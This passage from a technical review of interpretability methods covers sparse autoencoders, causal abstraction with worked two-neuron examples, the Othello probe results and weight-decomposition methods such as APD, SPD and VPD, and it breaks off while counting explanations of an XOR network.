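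A sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to merge latents that the network uses separately. Suppose a layer has four perpendicular directions of length 1, for red, blue, square and circle, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The activations for a red square are the sum of the red and square directions. An SAE with four entries could use those directions, with two entries active per picture, or it could have one entry per kind of object: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the absolute values of the active entries, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for separate latents and √2 ≈ 1.41 for merged ones. Training therefore favours the merged dictionary, however strong the penalty is.

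Finally, computing one quantity can leave others behind as by-products. Networks commonly use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Three of them can approximate x² between 0 and 3:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x-2), \qquad y = h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3.$$

At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 this gives exactly 0, 1, 4 and 9, with straight lines in between. The output depends only on the activations' component along the direction (1, 2, 2). Shifting the activations along (2, −1, 0) or (0, 1, −1) leaves the output the same, although the activations vary in those directions too as x changes. With ten neurons, there would be nine dimensions that don't affect the output, and the activations alone don't show which direction does.

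The weights 1, 2 and 2 are easy to look up here, but in a large network many calculations may share the same neurons. If a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions and each function uses ten neurons, the average neuron takes part in 20 functions. Each function occupies its own ten-dimensional region of activation space, these regions overlap, and later layers may use only one direction in each. An SAE could return many of the unused directions, which might look meaningful because the inputs that activate them would mostly involve the same subtask.

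### Does a different breakdown matter?

Defenders of SAEs accept some of these mismatches but argue that a different breakdown of the right features can still be useful. The only red things in the toy dataset are squares and circles, so we can find the effect of red by looking at the merged entries "red square" and "red circle" together. We can also make the same edits, since replacing "red square" with "blue square" gives exactly the activations we would get by replacing red with blue. On this view, a network's features don't come with human labels, and the researcher's job is to find a good translation.

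The critics answer that the same argument would justify stopping at raw neurons, since neurons describe the activations exactly and every linear feature is some combination of them. In their view, a decomposition has failed if a researcher has to study the later layers to work out which combinations matter. The defenders reply that people can read "red square" but not a list of 4,000 neuron values, and that knowing which concepts a network distinguishes would be a large advance even without knowing how it organises them.

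They also say that researchers can deal with regularities the network ignores by training a dictionary to preserve the network's final output as well as the layer's activations, or to imitate a layer's computation from input to output, as a *transcoder* does. This should help, but it gives the method information about the later layers, which is what the critics asked for.

I think the disagreement is mostly about what the dictionary is for. The merged dictionary is fine for a monitor, but it becomes a problem when we want to predict something new about the network. For example, if a red triangle appears, an account with a separate direction for red already covers its colour, while the merged dictionary needs another entry.

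Studying only the computation isn't enough either, because we have to relate an internal variable to the world to give it a meaning. We could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because the same weights might be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

If SAE entries mostly described what a network had learned to compute, they should look much worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the following versions of each model:

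- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- a copy randomised in the same way, except for the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

They then sampled 100 entries from each SAE. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each entry from texts that activated it. They then gave it texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the entry. The score is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect judgement.

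For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomised models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction quality. The smallest models showed a clearer gap in explanation scores. In a subset of the experiments, training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

A possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any one word or topic is absent from most sentences, and random weights preserve that sparsity. If the input to a layer is x = Dz + noise, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

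$$Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise}.$$

This has the same form with a different dictionary, so an SAE may still recover z. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

Their results did show one difference between trained and randomised networks. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, whereas in randomised networks entries at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. They also cite an earlier chess study in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

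A random network has not learned to use anything to predict the next word. When one of its SAE entries has a good explanation, the entry tracks a property of the text that was preserved by the network's random computation. A good explanation score is therefore evidence that an entry tracks some property of the input, but not that the network learned to use that property.

### Different seeds, different features

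Another problem is that SAEs don't always agree with each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 entries, on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights.

An SAE's entries have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs entries one to one between SAEs to maximise total similarity. Each entry has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activations. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner when matched by either direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of entries were shared, and only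 30% for an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's entries appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. So a good explanation doesn't guarantee that an entry will reappear when the SAE is retrained. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Older SAEs with the absolute-value penalty were more consistent across training runs than *TopK* SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

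To find out what the unstable entries are, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They matched entries by decoder direction alone, a looser standard than Paulo and Belrose's, and found that an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less often, and 38.9% of their explanations mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Removing stable entries worsened the model's next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower frequency.

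Although the individual directions of the unstable entries changed between runs, as a group they spanned nearly the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. This resembles the rotation problem for Gaussian latents, where the data determine a plane but not the axes inside it.

More data makes SAEs more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already near the reference level at 5 million, so it is a poor guide to whether the features have stabilized. The paper also proves that the dictionaries converge as data increases, but only if the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order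 of its entries, and training finds it.

### The case for a unique dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives conditions under which such a dictionary exists. It assumes that a model's representation of any input is exactly Az, where z lists a very large number of non-negative features, at most K of which are active at once. It also assumes that A never nearly cancels a combination of up to 2K features, and that the features occur in every combination of K, with enough variety in their strengths. Any other dictionary that fits exactly must then use more than K features for some input, unless it only reorders A's entries. An exact dictionary with fewer entries than A must use at least 2K features for some input.

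They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes that word plus another for "without the pavement". In a varied enough world, separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, with the right sparsity, these SAEs should still recover the most common features, and larger SAEs should recover more. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest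 variance, the overlap between datasets was at most 15%.

These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they first seem to. Peng and colleagues looked for the features of a small SAE in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose compared large SAEs of the same size, where rare features make up much of the dictionary. Both groups found that features that were active more often tended to be more consistent. SAEs probably agree on common features and differ on rare ones, though the two studies also used different models and matching rules.

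A stable dictionary doesn't even guarantee that two SAEs will describe the same input in the same way. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this with a dictionary that contains redundant directions. To see how it works, suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), ignoring the usual rescaling to length 1. Then

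$$(3, 3) = 3 \cdot (1, 0) + 3 \cdot (0, 1) = 1 \cdot (2, 1) + 1 \cdot (1, 2).$$

Both descriptions are exact and use two entries, so two SAEs could have this same dictionary and still activate different parts of it.

Nelson and colleagues show that this can't happen if the directions that occur together are close enough to perpendicular. For a dictionary D, they require

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dv \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v \rVert^2$$

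for some small δ and every v whose active entries come from two descriptions that occur in the data. If the data are also varied enough and reconstruction is nearly perfect, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and give nearly the same descriptions, apart from the order and signs of the entries.

They added three changes to the standard TopK design, one at a time. For each version, they measured the overlap between the active entries of two separately trained SAEs, from 0 for none in common to 1 for all.

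| SAE design | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Entries may be negative | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Also a penalty on directions that overlap | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Also a more powerful encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full method is almost perfectly consistent. On Pythia, it has the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, but acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small. Whatever the cause, the Pythia results are another reason not to judge consistency by reconstruction.

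### What uniqueness would settle

If someone fixed these problems and every training run on a given layer returned the same dictionary, this *statistical* identifiability would remove a source of arbitrariness, but it would not by itself answer the world-latent question.

Suppose an SAE trained on pictures of coloured shapes has four entries, and only one may be active at a time. It can rebuild all four activations only by giving each kind of object its own entry. Every successful run would find this merged dictionary, which has no entry for colour or for shape. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem requires every combination of features to occur, and red and blue never occur together in these pictures. A unique dictionary matches the world latents only if they satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and uniqueness alone is not evidence that they do.

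A unique dictionary would tell us even less about internal variables. The networks with y = z₁ and y = z₂ have identical activations, so a dictionary that is unique for one is unique for the other, even though the networks use different latents. The uniqueness theorem could also apply to a layer of random weights, provided that multiplying by them doesn't nearly cancel any combination of features. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues make the same point about sparse shift autoencoders, whose guarantee covers recovering concepts but not what the model does with them. Peng and colleagues' experiments don't address whether a network uses its latents either, because they study the models' output vectors, which no later layers read.

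A network can have definite internal variables even if SAEs trained on it disagree. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE training objective, which has many local optima. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve differential equations. SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35 after matching, but a measure of where causal effects were located stayed stable when the networks were retrained. Although the first comparison is between SAEs and the second is between networks, they suggest that a network's causal organisation can be more stable than the SAE directions we use to describe it.

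Gerasimov and colleagues' removal experiment gives evidence about whether the model uses the entries, because it measured how removing them affected the model's predictions. Removing stable entries had a larger effect, probably in part because they account for more of the activations, so removing them changes more of what the later layers receive. Researchers need more specific interventions to establish that a particular entry stands for a particular variable, and even these can give false positives.

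### How strongly papers word their claims

Interpretability papers often say that a model "encodes" or "represents" something when the evidence is that a probe can decode it. To measure how common such wording is, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the evidence and the wording of each on a three-step scale. *Observational* evidence, such as a probe, shows that two things are correlated. *Interventional* evidence, such as activation patching, shows that changing one thing changes another. *Counterfactual* claims are about what would have happened in a particular case, and the researchers also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique in this category.

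In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher step than the evidence supported. Most of these were one step too high, for example when a paper used patching to find a set of components and then called it "the circuit" for a task. In 12.4% of all claims the gap was two steps, for example when a paper used a probe and then wrote "encodes". These gaps were about as common in the body of papers as in abstracts, so lack of space doesn't explain them. Papers on practical applications had fewer gaps on average than papers on circuits. The survey names the work on Gemini's production probes as a good model because its claims are about how well the probes perform, not what Gemini computes.

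The survey was a pilot study, and its figure depends on how one reads certain words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that something is decodable, and "the circuit" can mean just the circuit they found. When Joshi, Mueller and colleagues stopped counting claims that relied only on such conventions, the share fell to 47.0%. They also ignored hedges such as "may encode" when rating the wording. The sample was not random, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main ratings under human oversight. Seven models, including Claude, then rated the claims with the same instructions. Their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

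Joshi, Mueller and colleagues stress that the figure describes how readers could interpret the claims. It does not measure whether the experiments were sound or what their authors meant. I would take "about half" as a rough estimate for these papers, and as a reason to check the method behind any paper's claim that a model represents something.

### The Othello board

Research on the board game Othello shows how a successful probe can identify the wrong variable. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs and capture a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without ever showing it a board, to predict which moves could legally come next. They then used probes to check whether its activations encoded each square as black, white or empty.

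Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra nonlinear layer were right about nearly every square. This suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes worked very well.

A little algebra explains both results. For an occupied square, let b be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the variable

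$$m = b\,t$$

is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". If the layer stores m and t along fixed directions, a linear probe can read m directly. The colour is b = mt, a product, so a linear probe for black would have to reverse its sign every turn. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply, and thus recovers the colour.

Black and white are the obvious world latents, and a good enough probe can decode them. But "mine" and "theirs" are more convenient for predicting legal moves, because the same rule then applies to both players.

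Both groups also edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This is much better evidence that the model uses the board state than a probe provides. However, in any single position, turning a black disc white is the same edit as turning "mine" into "theirs" or the reverse, so a successful edit there doesn't show which variable the model uses.

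An interchange intervention between positions with different players to move can test whether the model represents a disc as black or white, or as "mine" or "theirs". Suppose a square holds a black disc in both positions, with black to move in the base and white to move in the source. We copy the activation component that encodes the square's state from the source to the base. If that component encodes colour, the model's predictions should stay the same, because the disc is black in both positions. If it encodes "mine" or "theirs", the copy changes the square from "mine" to "theirs", and the model should predict moves as though the disc were white.

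## What makes a variable the network's own

The proposed swap between Othello positions tests two candidate variables by comparing the network's response with what each predicts. *Causal abstraction* extends this test from single variables to whole algorithms. We can work through an example by hand using a network with two neurons.

Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1. With ReLU(v) = max(0, v), it computes

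$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

We read the output as 1 if y exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | y | Output | a OR b | a AND b | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
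| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activations in this layer. If a and b are the world latents, no method can recover them separately from these activations, and even the best possible probe for a is wrong on one of the four inputs. The network still computes its output from some variables, and we can use causal abstraction to test proposals about what they are.

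### Matching interventions

A *constructive abstraction* gives each variable of an algorithm its own part of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, take the definition from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. It has three steps:

1. Divide the neurons into cells that don't overlap, one for each variable, and set aside any neurons left over.
2. For each cell C, choose a map τ that turns the cell's activations into a value of its variable V.
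3. Check that matching interventions have matching effects. For every input x and every set of activations v that we might write into the cell,

$$N(x;\, C \leftarrow v) = A(x;\, V \leftarrow \tau(v)),$$

where N is the network's output and A is the algorithm's. The same must hold when we overwrite several cells at once.

Take an algorithm that computes "a OR b" and "a AND b", then outputs 1 if OR is true and AND is false. We assign OR to h₁ and AND to h₂, and in both cases τ counts any positive activation as true. Over the four inputs, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and h₂ takes the values 0 and 1. Interchange interventions can therefore produce six combinations:

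| h₁ | h₂ | y | Network's output | OR | AND | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | false | true | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | true | false | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | true | true | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | true | false | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | true | true | 0 |

The outputs agree in every row, so "OR at h₁, AND at h₂" passes every interchange intervention. This is a stricter test than giving the correct output on all four inputs. An algorithm that outputs 1 whenever OR and AND differ also does that, but it fails in the second row, where it outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. None of the four inputs produces that row, so testing it requires an interchange intervention, such as copying h₂ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0).

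A variable can also be decodable from a cell and still fail. The neuron h₁ always equals the count a + b, so a probe can read the count from it. Suppose we assign the count to h₁, with an algorithm that outputs 1 if the count is 1. With (1, 1) as base and (0, 1) as source, copying the source's count changes the algorithm's output to 1. But copying h₁ in the network gives the activations (1, 1) and y = −1, so the network's output stays at 0.

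The OR/AND account has a limit too. If we overwrite the activations with (3, 1), then y = 1 and the network outputs 1, but OR and AND are both true and the algorithm outputs 0. The strict definition covers such values, so the account fails it. In practice, researchers use an *input-restricted* version, in which every value they write into a cell must come from running the network on some input, possibly with other such interventions in place. OR/AND passes this version because no input makes h₁ equal 3.

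### One variable or two

We could instead put both neurons in a single cell and let the pair hold one count from 0 to 2, with (0, 0) meaning 0, (1, 0) meaning 1 and (2, 1) meaning 2. The algorithm outputs 1 if the count is 1. An interchange intervention copies the whole pair, so the network and the algorithm both give the same output as they do for the source. This account therefore also passes every interchange intervention.

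The two accounts are compatible because the count is a coarser version of OR and AND. Only three combinations of OR and AND arise from inputs: both false, only OR true, and both true. The count renames them 0, 1 and 2. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) treats merging two variables as one of the basic operations that turn a detailed causal graph into a coarser one. It also shows that an abstraction of an abstraction is an abstraction of the original model. After merging, we can no longer predict what happens when we swap one neuron without the other.

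So the explanations in this example differ in their level of detail but don't yet conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that we can always describe a network at the coarsest level, with a causal model that has one hidden variable whose rule is the network's entire function. That description is correct but explains nothing, so learning that an algorithm passes the test tells us little unless we also know how finely it divides the computation.

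### Alignment maps

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so cells made of whole neurons can miss it. An *alignment map* α is an invertible function that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. We then divide these coordinates, rather than the neurons, into cells. After a swap, the inverse of α converts the coordinates back into activations.

Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map. The *identity* map keeps the neurons as they are, which gives an ordinary constructive abstraction. In their experiments, a *linear* map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so each coordinate is a weighted combination of neurons. A *non-linear* map can also bend the space, and they build theirs from a reversible neural network.

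For the two-neuron network, one linear map is

$$u_1 = \frac{h_1 - 2h_2}{\sqrt5}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{2h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt5}.$$

Since y = √5·u₁, the output depends only on u₁. With the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), copying the source's u₁ into the base and converting back gives the activations (2.2, 0.6), so y = 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, which is the source's output. The single variable "exactly one input is 1" therefore passes every interchange intervention at u₁, though neither neuron can represent it alone.

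In a large network nobody knows the right map in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. Each training example has a base input bᵢ and a source input sᵢ. Let A(bᵢ, sᵢ) be the algorithm's output on the base after we set the variable to its value on the source, and let p_α be the probabilities that the network assigns to outputs after the matching swap. DAS then adjusts α by gradient descent to minimise

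$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = -\sum_i \log p_\alpha\big(A(b_i, s_i) \mid b_i, s_i\big),$$

while the network's own weights stay fixed. When the algorithm has several variables, an example can swap more than one of them, each from its own source.

The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. On n pairs that DAS did not train on,

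$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N_\alpha(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\big],$$

where N_α is the network's most probable output after the swap and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree. In the two-neuron network, OR/AND has an IIA of 100%. The false account that puts the count at h₁ agrees with the network on 11 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, an IIA of 69%. A middling score can therefore come from an account that is simply wrong.

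DAS compares only outputs. Sutter and colleagues note that it never builds the maps τ that the definition requires, and that researchers take a low loss as sufficient evidence that these maps exist. The choice of the map α also matters, because a more powerful α makes the test easier to pass, and almost any algorithm can pass if α is unrestricted.

Causal abstraction gives no basis for choosing among the algorithms that pass its test. We need a further standard to say which variables are the network's own, and two of the main proposals are based on simplicity.

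### The simplest graph

The Apollo Research post *activation space interpretability may be doomed* is the source of the merged-dictionary example and of the proposal to define *features of the model* by the simplest causal graph. Each feature is a node, and an edge runs from one feature to another in a later layer if the network uses the earlier one to compute the later one. Besides few edges, the graph should have separate modules for circuits that do different things. The post states this in words. For coordinates u at each layer l, the part about edges could read

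$$\min_{u}\; \sum_l \#\big\{(i,j) : u_i^{(l)} \text{ affects } u_j^{(l+1)}\big\}.$$

On this view, the ground truth is the simplest description of the entire computation, and a variable is the network's own if it appears in that description.

With the neurons as nodes, the two-neuron network has six edges, because each input affects each neuron and each neuron affects the output. With u₁ and u₂ as nodes it has five, because u₂ doesn't affect the output, and dropping u₂ leaves three. The graph with the fewest edges therefore uses "exactly one input is 1" instead of OR and AND, but it is small because all the computation is inside the rule that computes u₁ from a and b. Without a limit on how complicated one node's rule can be, counting edges leads back to the trivial model with a single variable. The post offers its criterion as one way of making the idea precise, and doesn't say how to measure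 a node's complexity.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an earlier method designed to find sparsely connected features directly. It rotates and rescales each layer's activations to line up with the directions that most affect the next layer, and drops directions that don't affect the output. The method isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. In two language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, the connections stayed fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis.

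*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds the idea into training. It trains two SAEs at once, one on the activations h entering a block of a language model and one on the activations h′ leaving it. If s and s′ are their lists of entries, the objective is, in outline,

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lVert h' - \hat h'\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \left|\frac{\partial s'_i}{\partial s_j}\right|,$$

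where ĥ and ĥ′ are the reconstructions. The last term penalises every pair of entries in which a small change to one affects the other. In the two-neuron network, the slopes of y are 1 and −2 for the neurons but √5 and 0 for u₁ and u₂, so the rotated coordinates have one connection fewer. A slope describes only small changes around one input, so it is an imperfect count of edges, though the paper finds it a good proxy. The method also simplifies one block at a time, while the criterion is about the whole network.

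### Decomposing the weights

The Apollo post also suggests starting from the weights, since they contain everything about how the network computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) does this with *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which treats all the weights as one long list θ and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each the same length as θ, that add up to it. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if doing so involves neurons in several layers. Removing that component should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and on no others.

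APD minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{\Big\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2}_{\text{faithfulness}}, \qquad \underbrace{D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)}_{\text{minimality}}, \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{c \text{ active}} \sum_{l,m} \lvert\lambda_{c,l,m}\rvert^p}_{\text{simplicity}}.$$

Here κ(x) is the sum of the k components that matter most for the input x, as estimated from gradients, and D measures how much the outputs differ. The λs are the singular values of component c in layer l. Penalising them, with p between 0 and 1, favours components that involve few directions and few layers. Braun and colleagues base the design on the principle that the shortest description is best. In their view, components that meet all three conditions should count as the network's mechanisms. The ground truth is therefore a division of the weights into components, and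 the variables are whatever those components read and write.

APD was tested on toy networks whose mechanisms were already fairly well understood. One compresses five features, few of them present at once, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its weight matrix has five columns, and the network needs a column only when the matching feature is present, so the natural mechanisms are the five separate columns. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, can give at most two pieces here. APD found all five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones, but made them about 11% too small. In another network, 50 neurons approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), and APD found a component for each function. It did so even when the neurons were spread over two layers, though more components then mixed two functions.

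APD is expensive, because every component is as large as the network, and it works only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, the researcher has to guess k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into *rank-one* pieces u꜀v꜀ᵀ, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small trained function predicts each piece's importance g꜀(x), from 0 to 1, for the input at hand. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g꜀(x) and 1, giving masked weights W′, and minimises

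$$\Big\lVert W - \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} \Big\rVert^2 + \beta_1 D\big(f(x|W'), f(x|W)\big) + \beta_2 D_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c g_c(x)^p,$$

where D_layer repeats the comparison of outputs while masking one layer at a time. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount, so the output has to survive all of these partial removals.

The two-neuron network shows why partial removals are necessary. Its input weights are a matrix of four ones, which sends a + b to both neurons. On the input (1, 1), deleting this matrix leaves y at 0, so the weights look unnecessary. But halving them gives the activations (1, 0) and y = 1. The weights do matter for this input, but the effects of the two neurons happened to cancel.

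We can then compare three ways of splitting the matrix into rank-one pieces, by counting how many pieces each input needs:

| Split | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One piece per neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| One piece per input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If we split the matrix by neuron, the network needs the h₁ piece exactly when OR is true and the h₂ piece exactly when AND is true. But the undivided matrix has the lowest total, so SPD's objective favors a single mechanism that adds a and b, which is closer to the count than to OR and AND. The −1 in the formula for h₂, together with the ReLUs, separates OR from AND in this network. APD and SPD divide up neither the ReLUs nor constants like the −1.

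On the five-feature toy, SPD recovers the columns almost exactly, without the shrinkage. It also handles a version with an extra layer that defeated APD. On the toy with 100 functions, both methods split the weights into the neurons by function, but they disagree about the weights out of the neurons. APD found 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found a single mechanism that the network uses on nearly every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which result to expect, but they now think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of k. However, if β₃ is set too high, SPD also splits this matrix roughly by function, though its reconstruction gets worse. The researchers had designed the task and could inspect every weight, but they still needed the objective to help decide what the ground truth was.

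Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scale the approach up to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Random removals can miss rare combinations that damage the output, so their method, VPD, also searches for the worst ones. They illustrate the danger with a fake decomposition that invents a new component for every training input. Each component reproduces the right output for its own input, and together they reveal nothing about how the network works. Requiring the output to survive every combination of removals rules this out, because the invented components interfere with one another. The full objective is

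$$\beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The first two terms compare outputs under worst-case and random removals. The importance term is the same as in SPD, and the last term penalizes the size of whatever part of the weights the pieces leave out. The frequency term further penalizes pieces that matter often, because otherwise two unrelated mechanisms can merge into one rank-one piece.

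VPD produced about 10,000 usable pieces, of which the model needs 205 on average at each position in the text. Many of the pieces respond to coherent kinds of text. Keeping only the pieces that VPD marks as needed raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had after 12% of its training. However, the worst-case search finds sets of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal severely changes the output. The divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, since an adversary can add up tiny effects from parts of the network that are otherwise idle. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

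They also edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method did better with 947 examples, and they acknowledge choosing a favourable case.

Other researchers have begun to change the objective. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD's pieces are uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing, and proposes tying the decomposition of the weights to features of the activations.

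The two criteria are more similar than they seem. Bushnaq and colleagues say they ultimately want a short description of the computation, as in the simplest-graph proposal, and that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for it. They have no general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. They also caution that speaking of "ground truth" mechanisms outside toy networks requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist.

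## How many sets of internal variables fit one network

Researchers need a further criterion, such as choosing the simplest graph, only if more than one account passes tests by interchange intervention. A computer can try every candidate account when the network is tiny, but nobody can list all the candidates for a large network.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in the two orders that researchers usually follow.

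One approach is to first find a *circuit*, a part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a boundary and treating activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's gate, applied to the values of the neurons feeding into it, gave that neuron's value. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 valid interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

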